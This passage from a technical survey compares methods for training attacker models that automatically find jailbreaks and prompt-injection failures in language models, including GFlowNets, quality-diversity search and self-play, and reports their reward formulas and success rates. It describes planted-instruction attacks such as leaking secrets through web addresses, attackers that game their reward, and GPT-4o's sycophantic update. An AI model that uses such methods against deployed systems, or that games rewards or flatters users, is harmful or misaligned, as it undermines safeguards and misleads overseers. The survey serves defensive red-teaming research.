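which stays low if either value is low. A prompt with a success score of 0.9 and a novelty score of 0.1 gets 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5. They then combine this in the same way with a score for how well the target's reply fits an everyday text that the attacker received as a setting. If the prompt's wording is too close to earlier prompts, they multiply the whole reward by its wording score, which reduces it further.

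Their novelty score is based on the topic of the attack and uses embeddings from Llama Guard, which was trained to distinguish kinds of harm. Ordinary sentence embeddings can score prompts on one topic as more varied than prompts on many topics. Prompts about economic harm, written with many templates, scored 0.50 for variety on sentence embeddings, while prompts on many topics written with one template scored between 0.21 and 0.27. With the Llama Guard embeddings, the economic prompts scored 0.05 and the others between 0.11 and 0.15.

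The same gap appeared in attackers trained against GPT-4o. The attacker trained with plain reinforcement learning wrote mostly about hackers. The one trained with CALM, a method that rewards variety in words and sentences, wrote mostly about assassins. Its wording was more varied than the first attacker's (0.21 against 0.15), but its topics were less varied (0.011 against 0.021). RedTopic scored 0.139 for topic variety. On average, it found 50% more topic variety than earlier methods in the same number of attempts.

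Some of that advantage is to be expected, because Ding and colleagues measured topic variety with the same embeddings they used for the reward. Counting successes in each of 12 standard hazard categories is a somewhat more independent check. RedTopic's successes were spread more evenly across these categories than those of the other attackers that chose their own topics, with 21% more entropy.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

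A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, has a different goal from the start. It learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward:

p(x) = R(x) / Z,

where Z is the total reward of all possible outputs. Researchers also use GFlowNets to search for molecules, where a chemist would rather have many promising candidates than the single best one.

Taking logarithms turns the goal into a condition that every prompt x should satisfy: log p(x) + log Z − log R(x) = 0. Training minimises the square of the left-hand side,

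(log p(x) + log Z − log R(x))²,

which researchers call the trajectory-balance loss. Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so the trainer treats log Z as one more number to learn alongside the attacker's parameters.

Suppose only three prompts exist, with rewards of 6, 3 and 1, so Z is 10. An attacker that writes them 90%, 9% and 1% of the time has losses of 0.16, 1.45 and 5.30. Training lowers the probability of the first prompt, even though it earns the most, because 90% is more than its 60% share of the total reward. Training raises the other two probabilities until the attacker writes the three prompts 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. An attacker trained for expected reward would instead move towards writing only the first.

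The condition holds for every prompt, no matter which model wrote it, so the trainer can learn from old prompts or from prompts sampled with extra randomness to explore. Lee and colleagues drew about half their training prompts from a replay buffer, a store of earlier prompts. Ordinary reward training tends to lose attacks that have become too rare to appear in a batch, but a stored attack keeps appearing in batches, and its loss grows as its probability falls below its share.

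### The same goal by another route

Lee and colleagues defined the reward as

R(x) = exp(average log-probability of harm / β) × p_ref(x)^(1/γ),

where the judge estimates the probability of harm in each reply and p_ref is the reference model. With γ = 1, a GFlowNet trained on this reward aims at the reference model multiplied by an exponential of the score. That is also the optimum under a KL penalty. If both methods used the same score, a perfectly trained attacker would be the same in either case, so any difference would have to come from how training gets there. Reusing old successes is the likeliest reason, given how easily ordinary training loses them.

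The methods that Lee and colleagues compared used different rewards, however. The reward was the judge's probability for their reinforcement-learning baselines and the logarithm of that probability for the GFlowNet. If the reference model writes two prompts equally often, and the judge gives one a 1% probability of harm and the other 0.1%, the KL-penalised optimum at β = 0.1 favours the first by a factor of only 1.09. The GFlowNet's target favours it by a factor of 10¹⁰. The logarithm therefore provides a training signal even when every attempt looks like a failure, but it risks optimising for tiny differences in the judge's output. Part of the GFlowNet's advantage may come from this choice of reward rather than from its loss.

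Even so, the GFlowNet on its own did poorly against safety-trained targets. The table shows results for attackers trained against Gemma 2B, including how well their prompts worked on ten other open-weight models.

| Attacker | Success on Gemma 2B | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 18.3% | 8–27% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 98.5% | 0% on nine, 91% on one |
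| Novelty bonus | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 4–44% |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85.2% | 23–77% |

The method in the last row adds a second stage. Lee and colleagues took the attacker from before GFlowNet training and trained it to imitate stored prompts that had passed set thresholds for harm and fluency, weighting each prompt equally. They suggest that the GFlowNet stage struggled because safety training made successes rare and because β and γ are hard to balance.

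One of their examples shows how unbalanced the rewards can be. Three grammatical prompts were all almost certain to succeed, but the reference model assigned one of them, a short and ordinary sentence, a much higher probability than the other two. Its total reward was about 10²⁵ times the next highest, so an attacker that sampled prompts in proportion to reward would practically never write the others. Counting every good prompt equally removes this imbalance, much as *DiveR-CT* does by treating success as a threshold to meet.

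The two stages were also faster than the alternatives. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, the GFlowNet stage took just under 42 hours and the imitation stage took another two hours, while training with a novelty bonus took more than four days and plain reinforcement learning took more than five. A tester can attack a new target by rescoring the stored prompts and repeating only the second stage. In a separate test, 65% of the prompts from an attacker trained against Llama 2 also worked on GPT-4o.

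Lee and colleagues first trained the attacker on 3,003 harmful prompts from existing datasets. *DiveR-CT* objects that a GFlowNet has no specific incentive to look for kinds of attack that its starting data lacks.

### What Stable-GFlowNet repairs

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, blame much of the remaining repetition on the learned estimate of Z. While the estimate is wrong, every prompt's loss is wrong too, and the attacker may settle on a narrow set of attacks. They remove Z by comparing prompts in pairs:

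[log (p(x₁) / p(x₂)) − log (R(x₁) / R(x₂))]²

Z cancels because it appears in both halves of the comparison. Averaged over pairs, this loss is twice the variance of log p(x) − log R(x). When the attacker samples prompts in proportion to reward, that difference equals −log Z for every prompt, so its variance is zero.

The target's reply and the judge's score both vary from run to run, so comparing two rewards can amplify the noise. Kwon and colleagues therefore ignore any pair whose log rewards differ by less than 0.5. They also replace the reference model's probability in the reward with a filter, which gives a prompt no reward if the average log-probability of its seven least likely tokens is too low. The filter rejects gibberish but otherwise doesn't favour ordinary sentences over unusual ones.

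Kwon and colleagues drew 1,024 prompts from each attacker and grouped the successful ones by embedding. The attacker and the target were both 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Stable-GFlowNet found 134 distinct attacks on average, compared with 18 for the ordinary GFlowNet, 4 for the novelty bonus and 3 for plain reinforcement learning. Its success rate was 92.6%, about the same as the ordinary GFlowNet's 93.8%. Kwon and colleagues describe the ordinary GFlowNet as the original loss with a replay buffer and don't mention the imitation stage that had helped Lee and colleagues so much, so the sevenfold gain may overstate the improvement over Lee and colleagues' full method.

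Their tests of the separate parts show where the gain came from.

| Version | Distinct attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss, reference model in the reward | 14 | – |
| Original loss, fluency filter | 67 | 85.8% |
| Pairwise loss, fluency filter | 108 | 82.9% |
| Loss centred on the batch average, fluency filter | 106 | 91.4% |
| Pairwise loss, fluency filter, small differences ignored | 121 | 92.2% |

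The fluency filter alone multiplied the count by nearly five. It changes which attacks the attacker aims for, so most of the proportional gain came from a better goal and less from the more stable loss.

Comparing pairs isn't essential either. The version that replaces log Z with an average over the current batch found almost as many attacks. The pairwise and batch-average losses differ only by a factor of two when the trainer compares every pair in the batch, yet their success rates were 8.5 points apart, which suggests that much of that gap is due to chance. The increase from 108 to 121 attacks is therefore weak evidence for ignoring small differences.

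On other models, the advantage was less consistent. Against gpt-oss-20b, which the attacker hadn't trained on, Stable-GFlowNet found 90 distinct attacks on average, compared with 78 for an attacker that had only seen examples in its prompt. Stable-GFlowNet's count varied by about 24 between runs, so it is hard to tell which attacker does better on this measure, although a much larger share of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts worked.

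### Keeping the best prompt in each cell

Quality-diversity search defines variety in advance. It uses a grid of harms and attack styles, like the one Wang and colleagues use to measure coverage, and keeps the best prompt found so far for each cell. A new prompt competes only with the prompt in its own cell, so a strong role-play attack can't displace a weak one that uses slang.

Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method, searches in this way without training an attacker. It takes a stored prompt, has a language model alter it, and keeps the result if it is an improvement. Ruby Teaming adds a memory of earlier successes. Wang and colleagues instead train attackers to fill the grid. Each attacker receives a kind of harm and a style, and its reward is

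P(right kind of harm) × P(right style) × P(harmful reply).

If any factor is near zero, so is the reward, so an attacker can't get a high reward by using the same trick everywhere. Wang and colleagues train four attackers at once with the GFlowNet loss and regularly reassign the styles, giving each attacker those it produces most. The replay buffer has a separate compartment for each cell.

The grid has 154 cells, so the maximum score is 154. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the trained attackers scored 102, compared with 80 for an ordinary GFlowNet, 64 for plain reinforcement learning, 46 for Ruby Teaming and 32 for Rainbow Teaming. Training took about 48 hours instead of 112 because the attackers ran in parallel. When a different model relabelled the styles, the attackers still led the GFlowNet by 96 to 72, so one judge's labelling doesn't explain the lead.

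The comparison favours an attacker trained on the grid, though, since the other trained attackers never learned which cells they would have to fill. Naming the cell made a large difference. Wang and colleagues also trained an attacker only to imitate examples, with the cell's kind of harm and style stated in its instructions. Against Qwen2.5 7B it scored 101.1, about the same as the 101.3 scored by the GFlowNet, which had reinforcement learning but no such instructions.

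Kwon and colleagues provide some evidence on what a fixed grid misses. They trained copies of the target to refuse the prompts that each method had found, then attacked the copies with Stable-GFlowNet. The attacks succeeded 83% of the time against the copy trained on Rainbow Teaming's prompts, but only 23% against the one trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's, even though Rainbow Teaming had found more distinct attacks (33, compared with 18). The ordinary GFlowNet probably finds attacks similar to Stable-GFlowNet's, which would help explain why its copy resisted more of them. Still, filling more cells or forming more clusters evidently doesn't guarantee a better defence.

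### Comparing the methods

The studies below used different targets, judges and measures of variety, so their results show only how each method compared with its own baselines.

| Method | What the training signal favours | Added cost | Result | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonus | Success, plus difference from earlier prompts | A growing record and several weights to tune | Wording variety of 0.57, against 0.04 for plain reinforcement learning | Signal fades, and safety-trained targets can leave it with no successes |
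| *DiveR-CT* | Variety, once average success reaches a threshold | A search for similar prompts and an adjustable weight | Wording variety of 0.75, against 0.57 for the novelty bonus | Embeddings may count one trick on many subjects as many attacks |
| RedTopic | Success and a new topic together | A safety model to embed every exchange | 50% more topic variety per attempt | Sees only the topics its safety model can tell apart |
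| GFlowNet, then imitation | A share of attempts in proportion to reward, then equal weight for all good prompts | A store of prompts and two more hours of training | 85% success, against 12% without imitation | Relies on a starting set of harmful prompts |
| Stable-GFlowNet | A share of attempts in proportion to reward, among fluent prompts | A fluency check and more settings | 134 distinct attacks, against 18 for an ordinary GFlowNet | Small target, and an uncertain lead on unfamiliar models |
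| Quality-diversity training | Success in an assigned cell | Several attackers, and judges for harm and style | 102 of 154 points, against 80 for an ordinary GFlowNet | Doesn't reward variety outside the grid |

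## Choosing what to ask about before choosing the words

A tester who writes a probing prompt has to decide which failure to look for, then how to word the prompt to cause it. An attacker model that gets the same reward for any failure learns a lot about wording, but it gets no extra reward for finding failures that are hard to cause. Suppose 40% of its prompts about insults succeed and only 4% of its prompts about privacy do. Each privacy prompt then lowers its average reward, so training moves it towards insults. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a 2026 paper by Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA, warns that an attacker rewarded by a content-safety classifier may end up drawing out only profanity, even though the classifier can detect many other failures.

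A developer can prevent this by choosing the goal and giving it to the attacker. If the trainer also compares attempts only with others at the same goal, as the Commonwealth Bank's does, a rare success on privacy stands out instead of being outweighed by easy successes on insults. The variety of goals then comes from a list, which a language model can easily write, and training only has to improve the wording.

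### A success rule for every goal

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) used this division to build an attacker. The team first had a language model write goals, each with a rule for recognising success. They gave the model sample pairs, such as "say you have won a car" with "mentions winning a car", and it wrote 200 more. For harmful requests, a model turned messages written by human testers into goals and rules. The rules had to be specific, so "explains in detail how to embezzle money" was better than a rule about crime in general.

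Each rule becomes a yes-or-no question about the target's reply, and the reward is the probability that a judge model answers yes. This allows training on goals that no general classifier covers. For example, if a web page contains a planted instruction to add a certain link, adding it to the reply is a failure only because the user didn't ask for it.

The attacker receives the goal and a simple example of an attack, and part of its reward depends on how closely its own attack resembles the example. The examples rarely work, but they differ from one another, which helps keep the attacks varied.

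Attacks on different goals can still share a template, such as a request for a satirical article. The trainer therefore asks for five attempts in a row at the same goal and reports after each one whether it worked. From the second attempt on, the attacker earns more for differing from the most similar earlier attempt. Ordinary embeddings would make all five look alike because they share a goal, so the team removes the part of each embedding that describes the goal:

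style(x) = e(x) − P e(x),

where e(x) is the embedding of prompt x, and P projects it onto the space spanned by the example attacks in the batch. Suppose an embedding had just two numbers, one for the goal and one for the style. Two attempts at one goal in opposite styles might be (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.8, but without the goal number it is −1, the lowest possible.

The full reward multiplies the scores for success, brevity, closeness to the example, and difference in style. The closeness score applies only to the first attempt, and the style score applies only to later ones. Brevity matters because an attacker can make its prompts look different by padding them with arbitrary text.

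### Attackers that ignored their goals

Beutel and colleagues trained attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo and tested them with ten attempts per goal. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the variety of style, with higher numbers meaning more variety. Plain reinforcement learning and the novelty bonus need one general score for every goal, so the team couldn't use them for planted instructions.

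| Attacker | Planted instructions: success | Planted instructions: style variety | Harmful requests: success | Harmful requests: style variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example, no training | 2% | 0.78 | 1% | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | – | – | 96% | 0.05 |
| Novelty bonus | – | – | 69% | 0.21 |
| Rules and examples | 32% | 0.56 | 89% | 0.31 |
| Rules, examples and repeated attempts | 42% | 0.50 | 86% | 0.38 |
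| The same, rewarded for style only | 35% | 0.62 | 79% | 0.48 |

Rewarding differences in style made the attacks more varied but lowered the success rate by about seven percentage points on both tasks. The size of that drop is uncertain because each method had only three training runs, and results differed widely between runs. The drop also matters less to a tester who can try several times. On harmful requests, when the team counted only the best of the ten attempts at each goal, the attackers trained on repeated attempts and those trained with plain reinforcement learning both reached 100%.

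A more serious problem is that the success rates for harmful requests count any reply that OpenAI's general moderation classifier flagged. When replies were judged by the rule for the assigned goal, the attacker trained on single attempts succeeded 15% of the time, and those trained on repeated attempts only 3%. They had mostly learned to elicit harmful replies that had little to do with the goal.

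This happens because the success score for harmful requests was the average of the goal's own rule and the moderation classifier. An attack that triggers the classifier but ignores the goal can earn half the full score. If failed attempts earn nothing, pursuing the goal earns more on average only when it fully succeeds more than half the time. Multiplying the two scores would remove this shortcut, but it would make rewards sparse again, because the attacker would earn almost nothing until it satisfied both.

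With planted instructions, the rule was the only measure of success, and the attackers satisfied it in 32% to 42% of attempts. Separating the goal from the wording therefore seems to work only if the attacker can't get much reward without pursuing the goal. A further test on harmful requests, with one run per version, fits this explanation. Adding the rules alone left the attacks about as uniform as under plain reinforcement learning, while rewarding closeness to the examples made them clearly more varied.

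In GPT‑Red's training, the attacker also receives its goal, such as getting the target to post a secret key to a web address, before it writes anything. OpenAI describes earlier trained attackers, including the 2024 one, as limited to narrow goals and few environments.

### From a plain-language goal to an attack

Padmakumar and colleagues wanted an attacker that could pursue a goal it had never trained on, given only a description in ordinary language. From that description, a large model, Qwen3-235B, first writes 100 specific examples of the goal, 20 ways to disguise such a request, and five yes-or-no questions for judging the reply. For malware, one example is a script that deletes a user's files, and one disguise is to claim that the request is for research. The attacker's instructions combine the goal with one example and one disguise, so these lists give 2,000 different starting points.

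The attacker was Qwen3-8B, a small model with ordinary safety training. It received a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output in the wrong format. Its 15 training goals mostly concerned insults, threats and other offensive language. The unseen goals mostly concerned code, such as writing malware or importing software packages that don't exist.

The team tried two judges during training, Qwen3-8B and the target itself. Using the target generally produced better attackers and removed the need for a separate judge. But a model may be lenient with its own replies, as gpt-oss-120b seemed to be in the experiments by Burzyński and colleagues. Leniency can't explain the whole gain, since the final tests used other judges. Qwen3-235B scored the attacks on trained goals. For unseen goals, the team used detectors from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses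 in language models. These detectors mostly search replies for fixed patterns.

| Attacker | Trained goals | Unseen goals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without training | 33.9% | 20.9% |
| Best attacker on trained goals | 85% | 29.4% |
| Best attacker trained against Qwen3-8B | – | 37.8% |

The untrained attacker received the same detailed instructions, so the examples and disguises made a third of the attacks on trained goals work without any training. Training added about 51 points on those goals but only 8 to 17 on unseen ones. Part of this difference may come from the change of judge, because the tests on trained goals used the same kind of yes-or-no questions as the reward. Part is probably overfitting, since the attacker that did best on trained goals wasn't the best on unseen ones, and success on some unseen goals peaked before training ended. A developer who wants an attacker for new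 goals should therefore hold some goals back from training and use them to decide when to stop.

Training on many goals also seems to discourage cheating. In earlier experiments, the team trained attackers on one goal at a time, with a garak detector as the reward. The malware detector only checked whether the reply contained code, so the attacker learned to ask vaguely for a security script. With many goals and a separate set of questions for each, the team found no significant examples of such cheating.

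On some unseen goals, both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero because the expanded written description no longer matched the original goal. One goal was to leak data through the web address of an image, but the instructions didn't make clear that the reply had to contain an image. The attackers tried something related, so the detector, which searched for the image, found nothing. A zero can therefore mean that the attacker never tried the intended test, and a tester should read some of the prompts before concluding that the target is safe.

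The attacker's varied starting points didn't fully prevent repetition either. Successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more varied than those from the best trained ones. Adding a reward for variety helped in one configuration, where it also raised success on unseen goals. But it made training collapse in the configuration that had otherwise worked best.

### Searching for kinds of query

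Even with a good list of goals, an attacker can end up with prompts that no user would ever write. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, searches for categories of query instead of single prompts. A category is a description such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles."

The advantage shows up in the expected number of failures after release, which is

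number of queries × share in the category × failure rate within it.

If a chatbot receives 100 million queries, one in 100,000 falls into a certain category, and the chatbot fails on 30% of those, it fails 300 times. A prompt tuned to make the chatbot fail every time causes no failures if nobody types it.

To keep the search close to what people ask, the team collected 1.4 million opening messages, about 85% of them from two public collections of chatbot conversations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each message with ten attributes, such as topic, tone and format. The team combined these into categories of one to four attributes and trained two eight-billion-parameter models on the results. The category generator describes the kinds of query found in the data, and the query generator writes queries that fit a given description.

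A reward model then scores the target's replies against a written principle, such as "The assistant should not be sexist." Each of the 12 principles comes from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and has its own reward model. The team trained these models on pairs of exchanges for which GPT-4.1 mini had chosen the worse one. If two exchanges have scores r₁ and r₂, the estimated probability that the first is worse is σ(r₁ − r₂), which is about 88% when the first scores two points higher. A category's score is the average over 16 queries from the query generator.

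A filter model can also estimate how openly a query asks for bad behaviour. Any query that asks too openly gets the minimum score, which steers the search towards innocent queries that get bad replies.

The team tried two ways of searching. One trains the category generator with reinforcement learning, using the highest of the 16 scores as the reward because this raised the average more than rewarding the average did. The team left out a KL penalty because it made training unstable. Instead, they kept the query generator fixed, so the attacker can change the subject and style of the queries but can't tune their exact words.

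The other method involves no training. It keeps a pool of the five worst exchanges found so far, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet names five attributes they share. The query generator then writes new queries from subsets of those attributes and from random categories, and the worst of the new exchanges enter the pool. Each search soon settles near its starting point, so the team runs 15 at once.

The table shows the best category found for Llama-3.1 8B with 102,400 queries per method. Scores are comparable only within a row.

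| Principle | Random categories | Reinforcement learning | Repeated summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advocacy of AI supremacy | 2.9 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| No abuse of the user | 0.4 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| No support for illegal activity | −2.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| No religious discrimination | −0.9 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

Reinforcement learning usually reached slightly higher scores, but repeated summaries came close with far fewer queries. The team ran this comparison without the filter, however, and many of the categories described users who were openly trying to provoke the model. The best category that reinforcement learning found for abuse by GPT-4.1 mini had more than ten attributes, including an explicit instruction to be rude and profanity in Spanish. The scores are therefore good evidence that the search works, but they don't show how quickly it finds failures on innocent queries.

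The score also leaves out how common a category is. Suppose 1% of queries fall into a broad category where the target fails 0.5% of the time, and one in 100,000 falls into a narrow category where it fails half the time. The broad category causes five failures per 100,000 queries and the narrow one causes 0.5, yet the search would normally pick the narrow one. Reinforcement learning makes this worse by adding attributes as it goes. The method of repeated summaries stops at five attributes, which keeps its categories broader.

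### What categories reveal

With the filter on, the search found failures that would be hard to guess. GPT-4.1 mini recommended improvised weapons and lockpicks when asked for useful items in prison. Claude Opus 4.1 suggested insurance fraud and forged documents when asked for business ideas in the grey market for cars, which is unofficial but legal. Claude Sonnet 4, asked in Chinese for a casual essay about the Spring Festival, described its childhood and parents.

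Some of these are more clearly failures than others. A casual festival essay is often a first-person story, so a reader may not take the childhood as a claim about Claude. In another category, the user asked Llama for advertisements that faithfully reflected 1950s attitudes, so the sexism in the replies was partly requested. All seven targets date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may not share these failures.

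A single prompt can show that a failure is possible, but testing a category of prompts also measures how often it happens and helps find the cause. When Claude 3.5 Haiku received queries in Russian about the drawbacks of Paris for tourists, 29% of its replies presented migrants as a problem. Rahn and colleagues then changed one attribute at a time, such as replacing Russian with Polish or Paris with Rome. All 20 changes lowered the rate. They also took a category of prompts about a festival and removed its attributes one by one, always dropping the one that mattered least. They removed the requests for brevity and a set length first, then the use of Chinese, then the casual tone, which left the festival itself as the strongest influence.

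Rahn and colleagues also found that a question about future technology was far more likely to draw predictions of AI rule when it was in Chinese and asked for a list. They suspect such combinations have this effect because developers train models on separate datasets, from which the models learn accidental links between a query's form and a way of responding. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) develops this explanation and describes a similar search over attributes, which starts from a written description of the failure. If the explanation is right, a developer could use the attributes to find the training data responsible, which they could rarely do from one odd prompt.

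### Failures missing from the list

All these methods need someone to name the failure first. Beutel and colleagues need a rule for each goal, Padmakumar and colleagues a description, and Rahn and colleagues a principle. The prison question was an unexpected cause of a failure that the principles already covered. If a model failed in a way that broke none of the 12 principles, nothing would lead the reward models to score its replies highly, however many categories the search tried.

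A list of behaviours to test for can omit a failure that the people who wrote it already know about. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. OpenAI later wrote that the results of its automated behavioural tests had generally looked good. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its hands-on testing didn't explicitly cover it, and no test required for release tracked it.

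*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) is right that a ready-made classifier for failures determines much of what a tester can find. It also argues that red teaming has limited value if testers can already identify failures efficiently, because developers could filter them out of the training data or the replies. This goes too far, since a developer may know that a model shouldn't recommend weapons without knowing that a question about prison will make it do so. The paper's own method builds the classifier by interacting with the target, but the tester still has to start with a rough idea of what failures might look like.

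Two systems give the attacker more freedom, but only within policies or risk categories that people wrote beforehand. In *FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026), an attacker invents its own opening messages for a written safety policy, learns from a record of which ones worked, and extends each into a conversation. It succeeded in 21.7% of conversations with Meta's Llama Maverick, compared with 18.1% for an attacker that received the same policies as goals but didn't learn better openings. The gains on two other targets were similar or smaller. *CART* (2026) uses earlier results to choose which category of risk to test next.

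A developer could have a language model write a much longer list, but Yu and colleagues measured the variety of model-written queries and found that a longer list isn't necessarily more varied. Goals based on real conversations or human testers' attempts add ideas that a model might not produce, although they reflect what people have already tried. Similarly, OpenAI notes that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT‑Red missed.

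To find a failure that nobody has named, someone has to examine replies without a rule for what counts as a failure. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. A reward tied to a list of goals would not have captured that impression. A developer can set aside part of the testing budget for ordinary queries and have people read the replies. But if a failure occurs once in 100,000 replies, people would have to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

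## Training against a target that keeps changing

Most of the methods described so far leave the target unchanged and change the attacker's reward or goals. A developer can also teach the target during training to refuse or ignore the attacks found so far. Those attacks then stop earning reward, so the attacker has to find new ones.

The formula for the best attacker under a KL penalty shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the reference model writes two attacks equally often, and they succeed 90% and 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the best attacker writes the first about 20 times as often as the second. If a repair cuts the first attack's success rate to 5%, the best attacker writes the second about 245 times as often as the first. The developer also doesn't need to measure how much two prompts differ, because an attack counts as new if it still works on the repaired target.

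A changing target isn't enough by itself, though. R-Zero's question writer faced a solver that kept improving, but its questions still became repetitive. Repairing the target also makes the attacker's successes rarer, which can leave it with nothing to learn from. If fixing one weakness reopens another, the attacker can alternate between the two and win every round without finding anything new.

### Repairing the target between rounds

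*Active Attacks*, a method from Yun and colleagues, starts with an ordinary training loop. The attacker writes prompts, the target replies, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 estimates the probability that each reply is harmful. The attacker trains on this reward with the GFlowNet loss, which is meant to make it produce each prompt with probability proportional to the prompt's reward. The method also saves every prompt that scores above a threshold and keeps it for the whole project.

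After a fixed number of steps, the team repairs the target. They give it each stored prompt with an instruction to refuse, then train it to give the same refusals without the instruction, so nobody has to write refusals by hand. Each repair includes the stored prompts from earlier rounds, which makes it harder for the attacker to return to old weaknesses.

The team then restores the attacker to its state before reinforcement learning and empties its replay buffer, because the trained attacker has specialised in attacks that no longer work. Suppose it now writes a different, still effective attack once in 10,000 prompts, while the original model wrote it once in 100. The trained attacker would need 100 times as many attempts, on average, to find that attack.

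Each reset also erases what the attacker learned, so the project's results are in the store of prompts. After the last round, the team trains a final attacker to imitate the stored prompts from every round. With the smallest target, the GFlowNet training took 22 hours and 34 minutes, and the repairs added 1 hour and 18 minutes, just under 6%. A repair is quick because it doesn't require scoring new attempts.

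Yun and colleagues compared the method with an ordinary GFlowNet attacker that had made the same number of scored attempts. In the test described earlier, each attacker faced a copy of the target trained to refuse the other's prompts. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three runs.

| Target | *Active Attacks* against the copy repaired with GFlowNet prompts | GFlowNet against the copy repaired with *Active Attacks* prompts |
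|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.28% | 0.07% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.80% | 0.00% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.17% | 0.65% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.32% | 0.26% |

Before any repair, the GFlowNet attacker succeeded more often on Qwen than *Active Attacks* did (91% versus 77%). So the prompts from *Active Attacks* weren't simply stronger, and they must have exploited weaknesses that the GFlowNet prompts missed.

The size of the advantage is much less certain than its direction. Yun and colleagues describe the Qwen result as a gain of more than 400 times, but 0.07% is less than one prompt in a thousand, so a handful of prompts could change that ratio greatly. Results also varied widely between runs. On Gemma, the reported average and spread are possible only if two of the three runs almost never succeeded and the third succeeded about 79% of the time.

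The attacks on Qwen fell into 6 of Llama Guard's 11 harm categories, while each earlier method's published examples fell into only one. Variety grew for five rounds and then levelled off. The target may have had few weaknesses left, or this attacker may have been unable to find the rest, and the curve would look the same in both cases.

Some of the six categories may also be based on false alarms. In one published success, the attacker asked about the standard treatment for tetanus, the target gave ordinary medical information, and Llama Guard classified the exchange as harmful specialised advice. A false alarm like this would mislead only the attacker if the target did not change, but here it can also damage the target, because the next repair teaches it to refuse a reasonable medical question. The repaired Qwen model scored about as well as before on six general benchmarks, but those test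 knowledge and reasoning, not how often a model refuses harmless requests.

All of these models are small. The attacker had 1.5 billion parameters, and the targets had 1.5 to 7 billion. Models with up to 70 billion parameters were also trained on prompts found against the smallest target, and they then resisted more than 97% of the test attacks. But those test attacks also came from attackers trained against the smallest target. The result shows that large models can learn to refuse such prompts, which is easier than finding the failures specific to a large model.

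### One model in both roles

*Active Attacks* changes the target only a few times. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changes it at every training step. Its method, Self-RedTeam, uses a single model as attacker and target in turn. As attacker, the model rewrites requests. Some requests are harmful, and the attacker has to disguise them. Others only resemble harmful ones, and the attacker has to make them look suspicious while keeping them harmless. As target, the model replies to the rewritten request. In each role it reasons before it writes, and the other role never sees that reasoning.

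A judge then decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal. The target gets a positive reward for a harmless reply and a negative one for a harmful reply. It also gets a positive reward for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and a negative one for the reverse. The attacker gets the opposite of each reward, so this part of the game is zero-sum.

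Zero-sum games have a useful property at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Liu and colleagues prove it for a simpler version of their game. A reward model scores each exchange between −1 and 1, the target tries to raise the score, the attacker tries to lower it, and a plain refusal scores 0. If v is the average score at equilibrium, and r(x) is the average score of the target's replies to prompt x, then

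0 ≤ v ≤ r(x) for every prompt x.

The left inequality holds because the target can always score 0 by refusing everything. The right inequality holds because the attacker would switch to any prompt with an average score below v. So at equilibrium, no prompt gives an average score below 0, even among prompts the attacker never wrote.

This is a strong guarantee, but it applies only if training reaches an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may be hard in practice. It also defines "safe" by the reward model's scores, so it doesn't cover any harm that the reward model fails to detect. And because r(x) is an average, a target that samples its replies could still give a harmful reply to a prompt if its good replies to that prompt offset the harmful one in the average.

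The theorem also doesn't guarantee varied attacks or a useful chatbot. If no reply to a certain harmful request can score higher than a refusal, then an attacker that writes only that request and a target that refuses everything are at equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing alone. Liu and colleagues discourage this outcome in training by penalising refusals of harmless prompts. They also reward the attacker for preserving the intent of the request it was given, and both roles for using the right format. These additions are sensible, but with them the theorem no longer strictly applies to the game the model plays.

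The experiments are better evidence about variety. Self-RedTeam's attacks were 21.8% more varied, measured by sentence embeddings, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed target. The fixed-target attacker's prompts were varied at first but later clustered into a few groups, even though each started from a different request. Differences between embeddings can reflect a change of subject rather than a change of method, but that is less of a problem here because both attackers rewrote the same set of requests. Private reasoning also increased variety, by 45.3% over a version that wrote its prompts directly.

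If one model plays both roles, the model that a developer releases has also practised attacking, and anyone who can use it may be able to bring out that skill. OpenAI keeps its attacker, GPT‑Red, separate from its products for this reason.

### Many targets at once

GPT‑Red trains alongside a group of targets. In each round, the trainer takes an ordinary task, such as searching the web or fixing code, and picks one of the targets to do it. For an attack through outside material, the attacker can change one thing the target will read, such as an email or a file. The attacker earns a reward if the target then carries out the attacker's goal.

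The target earns its reward only if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task. The second condition keeps the target usable, since otherwise it could resist instructions planted in emails by never reading email. But the condition also means that neither side wins when the target resists the attack and leaves the task unfinished, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the theorem's conditions don't hold.

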